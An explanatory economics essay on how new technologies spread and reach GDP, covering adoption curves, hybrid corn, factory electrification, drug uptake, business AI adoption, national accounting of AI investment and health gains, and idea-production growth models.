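A new factory adds little to output until enough people want what it makes. Most new products start with few users and take years to spread, so much of the gain in output comes well after the first sale.

### The S-shaped curve

A graph of the share of potential users who have adopted a product usually looks like a stretched S. Growth is slow while few people know or trust the product, fastest when about half of the eventual users have it, and slow again when only the reluctant are left. Economists usually describe this with the logistic formula:

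share in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share that eventually adopts; m is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling; and b is the speed of adoption. The formula fits a process in which people learn from existing users, so new adoptions depend on both how many people already have the product and how many don't.

Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4 ÷ b years. Here are two hypothetical products that everyone eventually adopts, each with 1 percent of its users in year 0:

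| Speed (b) | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Years from 10% to 90% | Share in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Year 4.8 | Year 9.2 | Year 13.6 | 8.8 | 60% |
| 0.25 | Year 9.6 | Year 18.4 | Year 27.2 | 17.6 | 11% |

Halving the speed cuts use in year 10 by more than four-fifths, so a ten-year forecast depends heavily on the speed it assumes.

The logistic curve tracks the number of users, not how much they use the product. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic path when the amount of use is included.

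### Profit and the speed of adoption

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in US states and smaller farming districts. He could then study separately why areas differed in when use began, how fast it grew and the level at which it stopped growing.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributes differences in how hybrid corn spread mostly to profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so farmers with good land gained more from them. A farm that grew 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10 bushels, while one that grew 20 gained only 3 or 4. A large gain is also easier to notice when harvests vary with the weather. In the fastest areas, around Iowa, hybrids went from 12 to 88 percent of corn land in about four years, while in parts of the South this took about eight. Even in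 Iowa, farmers planted hybrids on only a small part of their land the first time.

Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn late mainly because suitable seed wasn't available sooner. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each climate, and seed companies went first to the largest markets, so good hybrids reached the South only in the mid-1940s, more than a decade after they reached the Corn Belt. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, use levelled off at 30 to 60 percent because hybrids often weren't profitable there.

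Sociologists had put more weight on farmers' education and income. Griliches thought these differences determined which farmers adopted first but largely averaged out across regions. He admitted that poor farmers and poor corn land were often in the same places, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. He was also not fully satisfied with a curve in which adoption depended only on time, and had tried a version in which it responded directly to profitability. If adoption does respond this way, the early speed of adoption may be a poor guide to the later speed for a product that keeps getting better or cheaper.

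Industrial firms behave similarly. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) tested a similar model on twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. According to Mansfield's later review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, it usually took more than ten years after an innovation's first commercial use for all the major firms to start using it. Firms moved faster when the innovation was more profitable and needed a smaller investment, and large firms tended to move before small ones. After starting to use a new method, firms took still longer to replace the old one, although late starters tended to catch up.

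### Adoption lags across countries

Few countries have records of how many firms use each technology, but many have totals, such as the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel from a new kind of furnace. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used such totals for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. In their model, use grows very fast just after a technology arrives and then slows, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have started recently. They used US data to estimate the general shape of this growth for each technology, then looked for the starting date that best fitted each other country's data.

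Countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after invention. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft put the average at 47 years and the median at 35, and reported that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. About a third of the country estimates were too implausible or imprecise to use.

The 45-year average includes poor countries that adopted railways or electricity very late, so it is a poor guide to the lag for a new product in the United States. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the method to 31 technologies and find an average of 41 years. Their trend for rich countries implies a lag of about 23 years for a technology invented in 1900 and 12 years for one invented in 2000, though individual technologies lie far from the trend.

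### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

By the late 1980s, many economists wondered why computers had done so little for productivity. In *Computer And Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David (1989) answered with the history of the electric motor and urged economists to allow enough time when they look for the effects of a new technology.

Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. But steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the power for US factory machines around 1900 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

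In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. The machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, which all turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced the engine and kept the shafts and belts. Others later divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a lighter single-storey building, and stop one department without stopping the rest.

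David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent a year. Over the same ten years, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent to nearly 80 percent. The surge in productivity came almost four decades after the first power stations.

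Owners had good reasons to wait, because electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914 and most existing plants still worked. Electricity was probably not the only cause of the productivity gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. David and Wright think electrification and higher wages reinforced each other.

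A firm that already owns a working machine has less reason to switch to a new kind than a firm starting from nothing. Suppose an old machine makes a part for $7 in wages, energy and materials, and a new one makes it for $5. Buying either machine adds $3 per part. A new firm will choose the new machine, at $8 per part instead of $10. The existing firm has already paid for its old machine, so it compares $8 with $7 and waits until the old machine wears out. If the new machine's running cost fell to $3, its total cost would be $6, and the existing firm would switch at once.

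The price of a new machine is often only part of the cost of adopting it. Firms also have to retrain staff, change their products and move equipment, and some technologies need investment by others, as cars needed roads and filling stations. Because this spending comes before most of the gains, productivity can look worse at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. AI could help engineers find a good factory layout without decades of trial and error, but a factory owner with a sound building would still have to decide whether replacing it was worth the money.

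### How medicines reach patients

New pills take time to spread because many people have to agree to their use. An insurer or government must pay, guideline committees must recommend the drug, doctors must prescribe it, and patients must take it. Old equipment doesn't add to the delay, since a doctor can switch a patient to a new pill without scrapping any.

Coverage alone can take months or years. US Medicare drug plans have up to 180 days to decide whether to cover a new drug. In Europe, surveys by the drug industry's federation have put the average time from approval to availability at about a year and a half.

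A high price can slow a drug's uptake even after an insurer agrees in principle to cover it. In 2015 the FDA approved two injected cholesterol drugs, Repatha and Praluent, which cost about $14,000 a year. Navar and colleagues (2017) followed 45,029 US patients whose doctors prescribed one of these drugs in the first year. Insurers approved coverage for 47 percent of the patients, but about a third of those approved never collected the drug, so 31 percent of the original group received it. Amgen, which makes Repatha, cut the drug's list price by about 60 percent in 2018.

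Doctors are slow to change what they prescribe. Entresto, a heart-failure pill from Novartis, cut the risk of cardiovascular death or hospital admission for heart failure by a fifth compared with an older drug. The FDA approved it in July 2015, and US guidelines recommended it the following May. But many doctors hesitated to change the treatment of patients who seemed stable. Sales were $170 million in 2016 and were still growing in 2024, when they reached $7.8 billion.

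Gilead's hepatitis C drugs spread much faster because they cured more than 90 percent of patients, usually in about 12 weeks. Their sales peaked at $19 billion in 2015, two years after the FDA approved the first of them, Sovaldi. Griliches found the same pattern with corn, which spread faster where its advantage was larger. Still, some state insurance programmes at first paid only for patients with advanced liver damage.

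Time to peak sales varies just as widely among other drugs. Sales of Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor peaked nine years after its 1997 launch. Sales of AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira peaked almost 20 years after its launch, helped by approvals for other diseases. Limited manufacturing capacity can also slow sales growth, as it did during the GLP-1 shortages. Peak sales do not always coincide with peak use. Gilead's sales fell partly because competition lowered prices and partly because cured patients needed no more treatment.

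### Does research take 17 years to reach practice?

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. The figure comes largely from Balas and Boren (2000), who added average delays from several sources. They counted about a year and a half from submitting a paper to its appearance in databases, about six years until reviews and textbooks included the finding, and 9.3 years until half of eligible patients benefited. The 9.3-year figure is based on only nine procedures, such as flu vaccination and eye examinations for people with diabetes.

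Later studies give some support to the number, but not to applying it generally. Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021) studied five cancer-control practices, including mammography and HPV vaccination, and found that it took an average of 15 years after a landmark publication for half of eligible people to use them. But Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable, because they measured the time between different events.

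Seventeen years is therefore a reasonable rough figure for routine practices that no company has much reason to promote, but a poor one for a new drug that a large sales force promotes. People often quote it as the time from laboratory to approval, which it does not measure. The delay can also nearly disappear. Because British hospitals already had dexamethasone and knew it well, they could use it as standard treatment for severe COVID-19 on the day the RECOVERY trial's result was announced.

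### How fast businesses are adopting AI

Individuals have been unusually quick to adopt generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that nearly 40 percent of US adults under 65 were using it within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet took about two years to reach 20 percent, and personal computers took three. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41 percent of people in the same survey series used generative AI for work by November 2025.

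Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau asks firms of every size whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. If every firm eventually adopts AI, this growth implies a speed of about 0.5 in the logistic formula. An older, narrower version of the question gives nearly the same speed. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that use by that measure rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025.

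| Innovation | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in the fastest areas | 1.0 | 4 |
| Hybrid corn at half that speed | 0.5 | 9 |
| AI in US businesses, 2025–26 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Electric motors in US factories, 1919–29 | 0.13 | More than 30 |

By this measure, AI is spreading through American firms several times faster than electric motors did, but only about half as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa. This comparison is rough because the corn figures measure land, while the AI figures measure the share of firms, including very small ones. Around the end of 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, or 32 percent when weighted by employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Use is also growing faster among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates that the share of firms with at least 250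 employees using AI rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. At that pace, going from 10 to 90 percent would take six or seven years.

Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in an index from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index covers Ramp's customers, who may not be typical, and it misses free tools. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI.

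Most of this use is still light. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the Census data, 57 percent of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. These firms resemble the Iowa farmers who tried hybrid seed on a corner of their land. Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on national productivity so far.

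There are several good arguments that AI will break with the historical pattern. A firm can subscribe to AI in minutes and cancel the next month, so a trial costs little. The models also improve as they spread, and those available in late 2026 are much more capable than the ones the executives had been using. Reorganising took factory owners decades, but AI agents could do some of that work for a company, such as rewriting its software or moving its records into a usable form. The executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

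But the surveys mostly show firms adding AI to existing work, much as factory owners once attached electric motors to old drive shafts. Most of the gain from electric motors came later, when factories redesigned their work around them. Rapid adoption shows that AI is easy to get, but it doesn't show how soon firms will make a similar change.

### From AI software to the products it helps invent

AI software spreads quickly partly because it runs on phones and computers that people already own. A new battery or building material has no such advantage. The average lags that Fink and colleagues estimate seem to show a wide gap between digital and physical technologies:

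| Technology | Start of the count | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 4G mobile networks | First commercial service, 2009 | 2 |
| 3G mobile networks | First public service, 2001 | 7 |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978 | 23 |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 |
| Solar power | First silicon cell, 1954 | 56 |

Much of this gap comes from the choice of starting date. The count for mobile networks begins when customers could first buy the service, while the one for solar power begins with a laboratory cell far too expensive for ordinary use. The solar figure therefore includes decades of research and falling costs, and AI might shorten part of that period. The mobile figures also measure how many people live within reach of a network, not how many use it.

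Physical products can spread fast when people replace the old version often. Pew Research Center found that US smartphone ownership rose from 35 percent of adults in 2011 to 77 percent in 2016, partly because many people already bought a new phone every two or three years. A new drug for a common disease can also spread fast if it works very well and insurers pay for it. AI could help by preparing the paperwork insurers require or identifying patients who would benefit.

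The industries that would buy many of the new materials and machines are adopting AI more slowly than others. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that information, professional services, education and finance lead in AI adoption in the national Census data. Farming, transport and construction lag, and manufacturing is in the lower half. The slower adopters also own a lot of long-lived equipment.

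How fast a new technology spreads depends partly on how long existing equipment lasts. Americans own roughly 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If every new vehicle from January 2030 had a better battery that AI had helped to invent, it would take until about 2039 for half the vehicles on the road to have one. Owners would switch sooner if the new cars saved enough in running costs to justify scrapping a working car, but factories would then have to build far more than 16 million a year.

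## What GDP counts, and when it counts it

GDP includes spending on research, data centres and factories while the work is under way, but it includes a new product only once someone buys it. Even then, GDP measures what people pay for a medicine, which can be far less than what better health is worth to them.

### Research and factories count as investment

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has counted research as investment since 2013. It values research mostly by its cost, since companies rarely sell their research. An American drug trial that cost $100 million a year for seven years would add about $100 million to GDP each year, whether or not the drug worked. If AI let a laboratory make ten times as many discoveries on the same budget, recorded investment in research would stay the same. The extra discoveries would add to GDP only through later products.

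Spending on AI enters GDP in different ways, depending on who buys what. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give examples like these:

| Transaction | Where it appears in GDP |
|---|---|
| An AI company rents cloud computers to train a new model | Investment in research |
| A consumer buys a chatbot subscription | Consumption |
| A government department runs AI models on a company's cloud | Government spending |
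| A foreign firm rents computers in a US data centre | Exports |
| A carmaker buys AI services for its production line | Nowhere directly, because they are an input to the cars |

GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians subtract spending on imported equipment. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio, including $60 million on servers from Mexico. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. The subtraction cancels the $60 million already included in investment, so buying foreign servers doesn't reduce American output.

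Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If AI investment goes from 2 to 3 percent of GDP in a year, it contributes about one percentage point to that year's growth, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 3 percent, it contributes almost nothing the next year.

By then the data centres should be selling services. Carpinelli and her co-authors estimate that a rack of advanced AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it could pay for itself in about a year if it is always in use. They conclude that sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. This assumes that rental prices don't fall much and that final users buy a large share of the services, since GDP doesn't directly count services bought by other businesses.

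### AI's share of recent US growth

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3.4 percent in the first estimate, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to the AI build-out. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. That comparison leaves out data-centre construction, which creates work in the United States.

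The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists must choose which categories to include. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the resulting figures for two quarters. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) looks at growth over a whole year, which smooths out swings caused by the timing of deliveries.

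| Period | Source | Before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | More than 1 point | 0.3 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Axios | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | Axios | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

Knightley concludes that AI accounts for about a third of current growth. This seems a reasonable upper estimate, because his categories include ordinary office computers and software. Much higher figures usually don't account for imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, for example, attributed 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software.

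Optimism about AI may also be raising consumption. Knightley estimates that households are spending about $144 billion a year more, or 0.44 percent of GDP, because technology shares have made them richer. So some of AI's effect on GDP comes from profits that investors expect but companies have not yet earned.

None of these figures measures whether the investment is useful. A new data centre adds the same amount to this year's GDP whether its computers later help design a drug or stand idle.

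### Has AI raised productivity yet?

American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s, according to the University of Chicago economist Syverson (2026). After ten years at the faster pace, output per hour would be 7 percent higher than at the old pace. But the acceleration began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI can't have started it.

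Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve reach a similar conclusion. They find only a small effect of AI so far and think the recent pickup probably comes from earlier causes, but they still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

Evidence from comparing industries is inconclusive. Syverson finds that productivity growth picked up more in sectors that use AI heavily, but the relationship is weak and could be due to chance. It becomes much stronger if he leaves out retail, where productivity accelerated with little use of AI, though he warns against reading much into the stronger result. Soto and his co-authors also find faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but the gap has not widened much over time.

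The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* roughly estimates how much generative AI could raise productivity. The share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. If AI makes people 15 to 30 percent more productive while they use it, the extra hours of use would raise national productivity by about 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The magazine calls this estimate almost certainly too generous because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use.

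The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the productivity take-off is already visible. Fortune (2026) reports that he cited a February revision that cut the government's estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. But the 403,000 jobs removed from the estimate are only about a quarter of a percent of US employment, so the revision is weak evidence of a take-off.

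Official figures may also miss improvements in AI itself. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the US AI sector's output was about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. At the starting year's prices, that growth in a sector that makes up 0.8 percent of GDP would raise GDP by about a fifth, but nobody thinks Americans became that much richer. The adjustment probably reflects how much computing AI companies deliver more than how much it is worth to their customers.

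### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can be misleading in a technology's early years even if statisticians measure prices correctly. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that early spending on training and reorganisation builds know-how that raises output for years, much as a machine does. But accountants usually record this spending as a running cost.

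Productivity therefore looks too low at first, because the figures include the hours people spend building know-how but not the know-how itself. Later it looks too high, because the figures include the extra output but not the know-how that helps produce it.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around AI, so the firm loses $2 million of output. From year 3, all 100 make goods again, and the new know-how earns an ordinary return of 20 percent on that $2 million, or $400,000 a year.

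| Year | Goods | Know-how built | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $10.4 million | – | 104 | 100 |

Measured total factor productivity (TFP) falls by 10 percent and then rises by almost 16 percent. True TFP doesn't change, because the firm has only earned a normal return on an investment that nobody recorded. If AI also made the firm more efficient, that gain would be additional.

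Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that TFP for the whole US economy was 11.3 percent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, mostly because of software. They infer the hidden investment from the stock market. If investors value a firm above the value of its visible assets, the economists attribute much of the difference to know-how. Share prices can also be high because a firm has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, so the true adjustment may be smaller.

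The J-curve makes AI's effect hard to judge, because weak productivity figures could mean either that AI is in the curve's early phase or that it does little. Syverson notes that the early phase can last well over a decade. But unrecorded investment would have to keep rising quickly to hide much growth. US GDP is about $33 trillion, so to hide half a percentage point of growth every year, firms' unrecorded investment would have to be about $165 billion larger each year than the year before.

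### How a medicine enters real output

When a patient buys a drug, the sale adds to consumption. To convert spending into real output, statisticians divide it by a deflator, which is a price index for that kind of product. In the third quarter of 2026, spending on health-care services rose at an annual rate of 7.4 percent, or 4.9 percent in real terms (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). The deflator therefore rose by about 2.4 percent. Real spending on prescription drugs grew faster, at 12.2 percent. These figures come from the first estimate for the quarter.

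A good deflator would separate higher prices from better treatment, but this is difficult when a new drug replaces an old one. Statisticians usually add the new drug to the index without recording a price change, in effect assuming that a drug costing twice as much is twice as good. So if a new pill costs the same as the old one and works twice as well, measured real output does not rise.

Patent expiry causes a different problem. Suppose patients buy 10 million packs of a drug a year at $100 each. The patent expires, generic copies bring the price down to $20, and patients buy 12 million packs. Spending falls from $1 billion to $240 million. If statisticians treat the copies as the same drug when they build the price index, real output rises by 20 percent. If they treat the copies as a new product, the index leaves out the price cut and real output seems to fall by 76 percent.

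Zvi Griliches and Iain Cockburn showed in 1994 that US price indexes contained the second kind of error. Since 1995, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has let generics replace brand-name drugs in the consumer price index after a patent expires, and it records the difference as a price cut. The drop in spending can be large. Worldwide sales of Lipitor fell from $9.6 billion in 2011, when its US patent protection ended, to $3.9 billion in 2012, although doctors kept prescribing the same molecule.

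### A cheap cure

A cure that costs much less than the treatment it replaces can lower GDP. Suppose a million people with a chronic disease each need treatment that costs $10,000 a year. A laboratory then finds a one-time cure that costs $2,000. Once all existing patients have taken it, only 50,000 new patients need it each year.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before the cure | After, savings not spent | After, savings spent elsewhere |
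|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the disease | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Extra output of other things | 0 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Contribution to GDP | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| The same, if statisticians counted people kept well | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

At first GDP falls by $9.9 billion, because the people who produced the old treatment have less to do. If patients and insurers spend the money they save on other things, and those workers find new jobs, GDP returns to its earlier level. The gain appears only in the last row, which values the health of a million people at the old price regardless of what their treatment now costs.

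The cure can raise GDP if it lets people work. If 5 percent of the million former patients take jobs that each produce $80,000 a year, GDP rises by $4 billion. If the cured patients also feel better than they did on the old treatment, and each value the difference at $5,000 a year, they gain another $5 billion of benefit that GDP does not include.

Something similar happened with stomach ulcers. In the 1980s, the acid-reducing drugs Tagamet and Zantac were among the world's best-selling medicines, and many patients took them for years. In 1982, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified a bacterium that turned out to cause most ulcers. A short course of cheap antibiotics can usually clear the infection. In 1994, an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had it.

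### Health gains outside GDP

Economists have tried to measure health care by its results instead of by the number of visits and pills. Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (1998) did this for heart attacks and found that the cost of treatment, adjusted for the extra months patients lived, fell by about 1 percent a year in real terms between 1983 and 1994, while conventional indexes showed medical prices rising quickly.

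Dunn, Hall and Dauda (2022) extended the idea to many diseases, using more than 8,000 studies of how much treatments cost and how well they work. In official figures, US medical prices rose by 0.53 percent a year relative to other prices between 2000 and 2017. After adjusting for quality, the economists found that these relative prices fell by 1.33 percent a year. Health care makes up nearly a fifth of the US economy, so using their index would add roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to real GDP growth. That is large compared with most estimates of AI's effect on productivity so far.

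Medical spending doesn't always improve health. In a trial version of a national health account, Cutler, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) compared spending with health outcomes for 80 conditions among older Americans. Between 1999 and 2012, the productivity of medical care rose by 1.5 percent a year overall. It rose very quickly for heart disease, but care for bone, joint and muscle conditions became more expensive without improving patients' health.

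GDP would leave out most of the value of a longer life even with a perfect deflator for health care. Murphy and Topel (2006) valued the increase in American life expectancy between 1970 and 2000 at about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly half of average annual GDP in that period. Their figure depends on the value they put on a year of life, which economists infer largely from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. Some of the gain in life expectancy came from changes outside medicine, such as less smoking.

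Longer lives can even lower GDP per person. A retired woman who lives ten years longer because of a new drug adds to the population for those years but produces little that anyone sells. If AI mainly helped medicine keep older people alive and well, it could improve life enormously and leave GDP per person flat.

### Novo Nordisk and Danish GDP

In a small country, one successful class of drugs can visibly raise GDP. Statistics Denmark first estimated that the Danish economy grew 1.8 percent in 2023 and would have shrunk slightly without the pharmaceutical industry. Most of that industry's growth came from Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide. The figures were later revised, but the industry remained just as important.

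The effect also works in reverse. In August 2025, the Danish government cut its growth forecast for that year from 3 to 1.4 percent, partly because Novo Nordisk was selling less than expected.

The same sales would be hard to see in American GDP:

| Novo Nordisk's worldwide sales | Amount | Share of Danish GDP | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase from 2022 to 2023 | $8 billion | 2% | 0.03% |
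| Total in 2024 | $42 billion | 10% | 0.14% |

These shares overstate the company's direct contribution to GDP, because sales include the cost of materials and of work in other countries. But Danish GDP includes some of the value of drugs that contractors make abroad, because the accounts are based on who owns the goods. This is one reason Danish output grew much faster than the number of factory jobs in Denmark. A drug from a Danish factory counts as an import in the United States, so its sale adds to US GDP only what American distributors, pharmacies and other local firms contribute.

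Raising US GDP by 2 percent through drug sales alone would take about 14 companies, each with Novo Nordisk's 2024 sales and all producing in the United States. Their combined sales would exceed the roughly $450 billion Americans spent on retail prescription drugs in 2023.

Drugs could have a larger effect on GDP by helping people work. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that US GDP would rise by about 0.4 percent if 30 million Americans took GLP-1 drugs and most of them benefited. In today's economy that would be about $130 billion a year, three times Novo Nordisk's total sales in 2024. The estimate assumes that people who lose weight will do much of the work that obesity had kept them from doing, which is harder to establish than the weight loss.

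## How growth models turn faster research into GDP

A forecast of AI's effect on GDP has to add up discoveries of different ages. A drug found last year adds almost nothing to output yet, while one found 20 years ago may be in use everywhere. The simplest way to do the sum is:

GDP gain in year t = v × [D(t) × F(0) + D(t−1) × F(1) + D(t−2) × F(2) + …]

*D* is the number of extra discoveries each year, and *v* is what one discovery adds to annual GDP once it is fully in use. *F*(*a*) is the average share of full use that discoveries have reached *a* years after they are made. This share is low at first because some products are still in trials, some lack a factory and others have few customers.

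### Ten times as many drugs from 2027

Suppose AI multiplies the number of drug discoveries by ten from 2027 onwards. A figure for 2036 then needs six assumptions:

- A discovery is a drug that is ready for its first human trial and will eventually win approval. The United States approves about 50 new drugs a year, so a tenfold rise adds 450 a year.
- Hospitals can test all of them without a queue.
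- Approval comes 5 to 15 years after discovery, and every time in that range is equally likely. The average is ten years, the same as IQVIA's median.
- Companies build factories during the trials, so sales start one year after approval.
- Use then rises in a straight line for eight years.
- Each drug in full use adds $1 billion a year to US GDP, through sales and through the extra work that healthier people do.

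By the middle of 2036, 30 percent of the drugs discovered in mid-2027 are on sale. They have been on sale for a year and a half on average, which is 19 percent of the way to full use. F(9) is therefore 0.30 × 0.19, or 5.6 percent. The same steps give the other shares:

| Year of discovery | Share of full use in 2036, current lags | Share of full use in 2036, all lags halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5.6% | 77.5% |
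| 2028 | 2.5% | 60.0% |
| 2029 | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| 2030 | 0 | 22.5% |
| 2031 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 2032 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2033–36 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up each column and multiplying by 450 drugs and $1 billion gives the gain in GDP:

| Case | Gain in annual GDP | Share of today's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2036, current lags | $39 billion | 0.1% |
| 2036, supply and adoption take half the time | $118 billion | 0.4% |
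| 2036, trials and approval take half the time | $401 billion | 1.2% |
| 2036, everything takes half the time | $956 billion | 2.9% |
| 2046, current lags | $2,109 billion | 6.4% |

Halving the lags makes the 2036 gain 24 times as large. In the early years, the gain grows roughly with the cube of the time since the first sale because three things increase together: the number of years whose drug discoveries have started to reach the market, the share of each year's drugs that are on sale, and the use of each drug. If every drug took exactly ten years to win approval, the gain in 2036 would be zero.

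Most of these assumptions are generous. Ten years of extra discoveries would eventually add $4.5 trillion a year, ten times what Americans spent on retail prescription drugs in 2023. If hospitals could handle only twice as many successful drugs as now, there would be 50 extra drugs a year instead of 450, and every gain in the table would be one-ninth as large. However, the calculation leaves out spending on trials, which the national accounts would record as investment much earlier.

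The average discovery may also become less valuable. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI makes ambitious research easier but also helps rivals replace a new product sooner. Under some conditions, as AI takes over more research tasks, firms first pursue more radical innovations and then, past a certain point, turn to safer and smaller ones. There is already some evidence that science is narrowing. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) cites Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 percent.

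### Ideas that get harder to find

Growth models usually replace the count of discoveries with a single stock of ideas, A, which stands for everything that lets the same workers and machines produce more. An idea production function describes how research adds to it:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

R is research input, such as the number of scientists or the research budget, and ν is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as much research yields twice as many ideas. A smaller λ means that some researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

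growth of A = ν × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

If φ is 1, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate permanently. If φ is below 1, growth slows unless research keeps expanding. A one-time increase in research then raises the level of GDP but not its long-run growth rate, and the full gain can take decades to arrive.

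Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by dividing growth rates by the amount of research. They found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked. Keeping up the pace of Moore's law, for example, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the whole US economy, they estimated 1 − φ at 3.1. Each time the economy's productivity doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate therefore takes nearly nine times as much research (2^3.1 ≈ 8.6).

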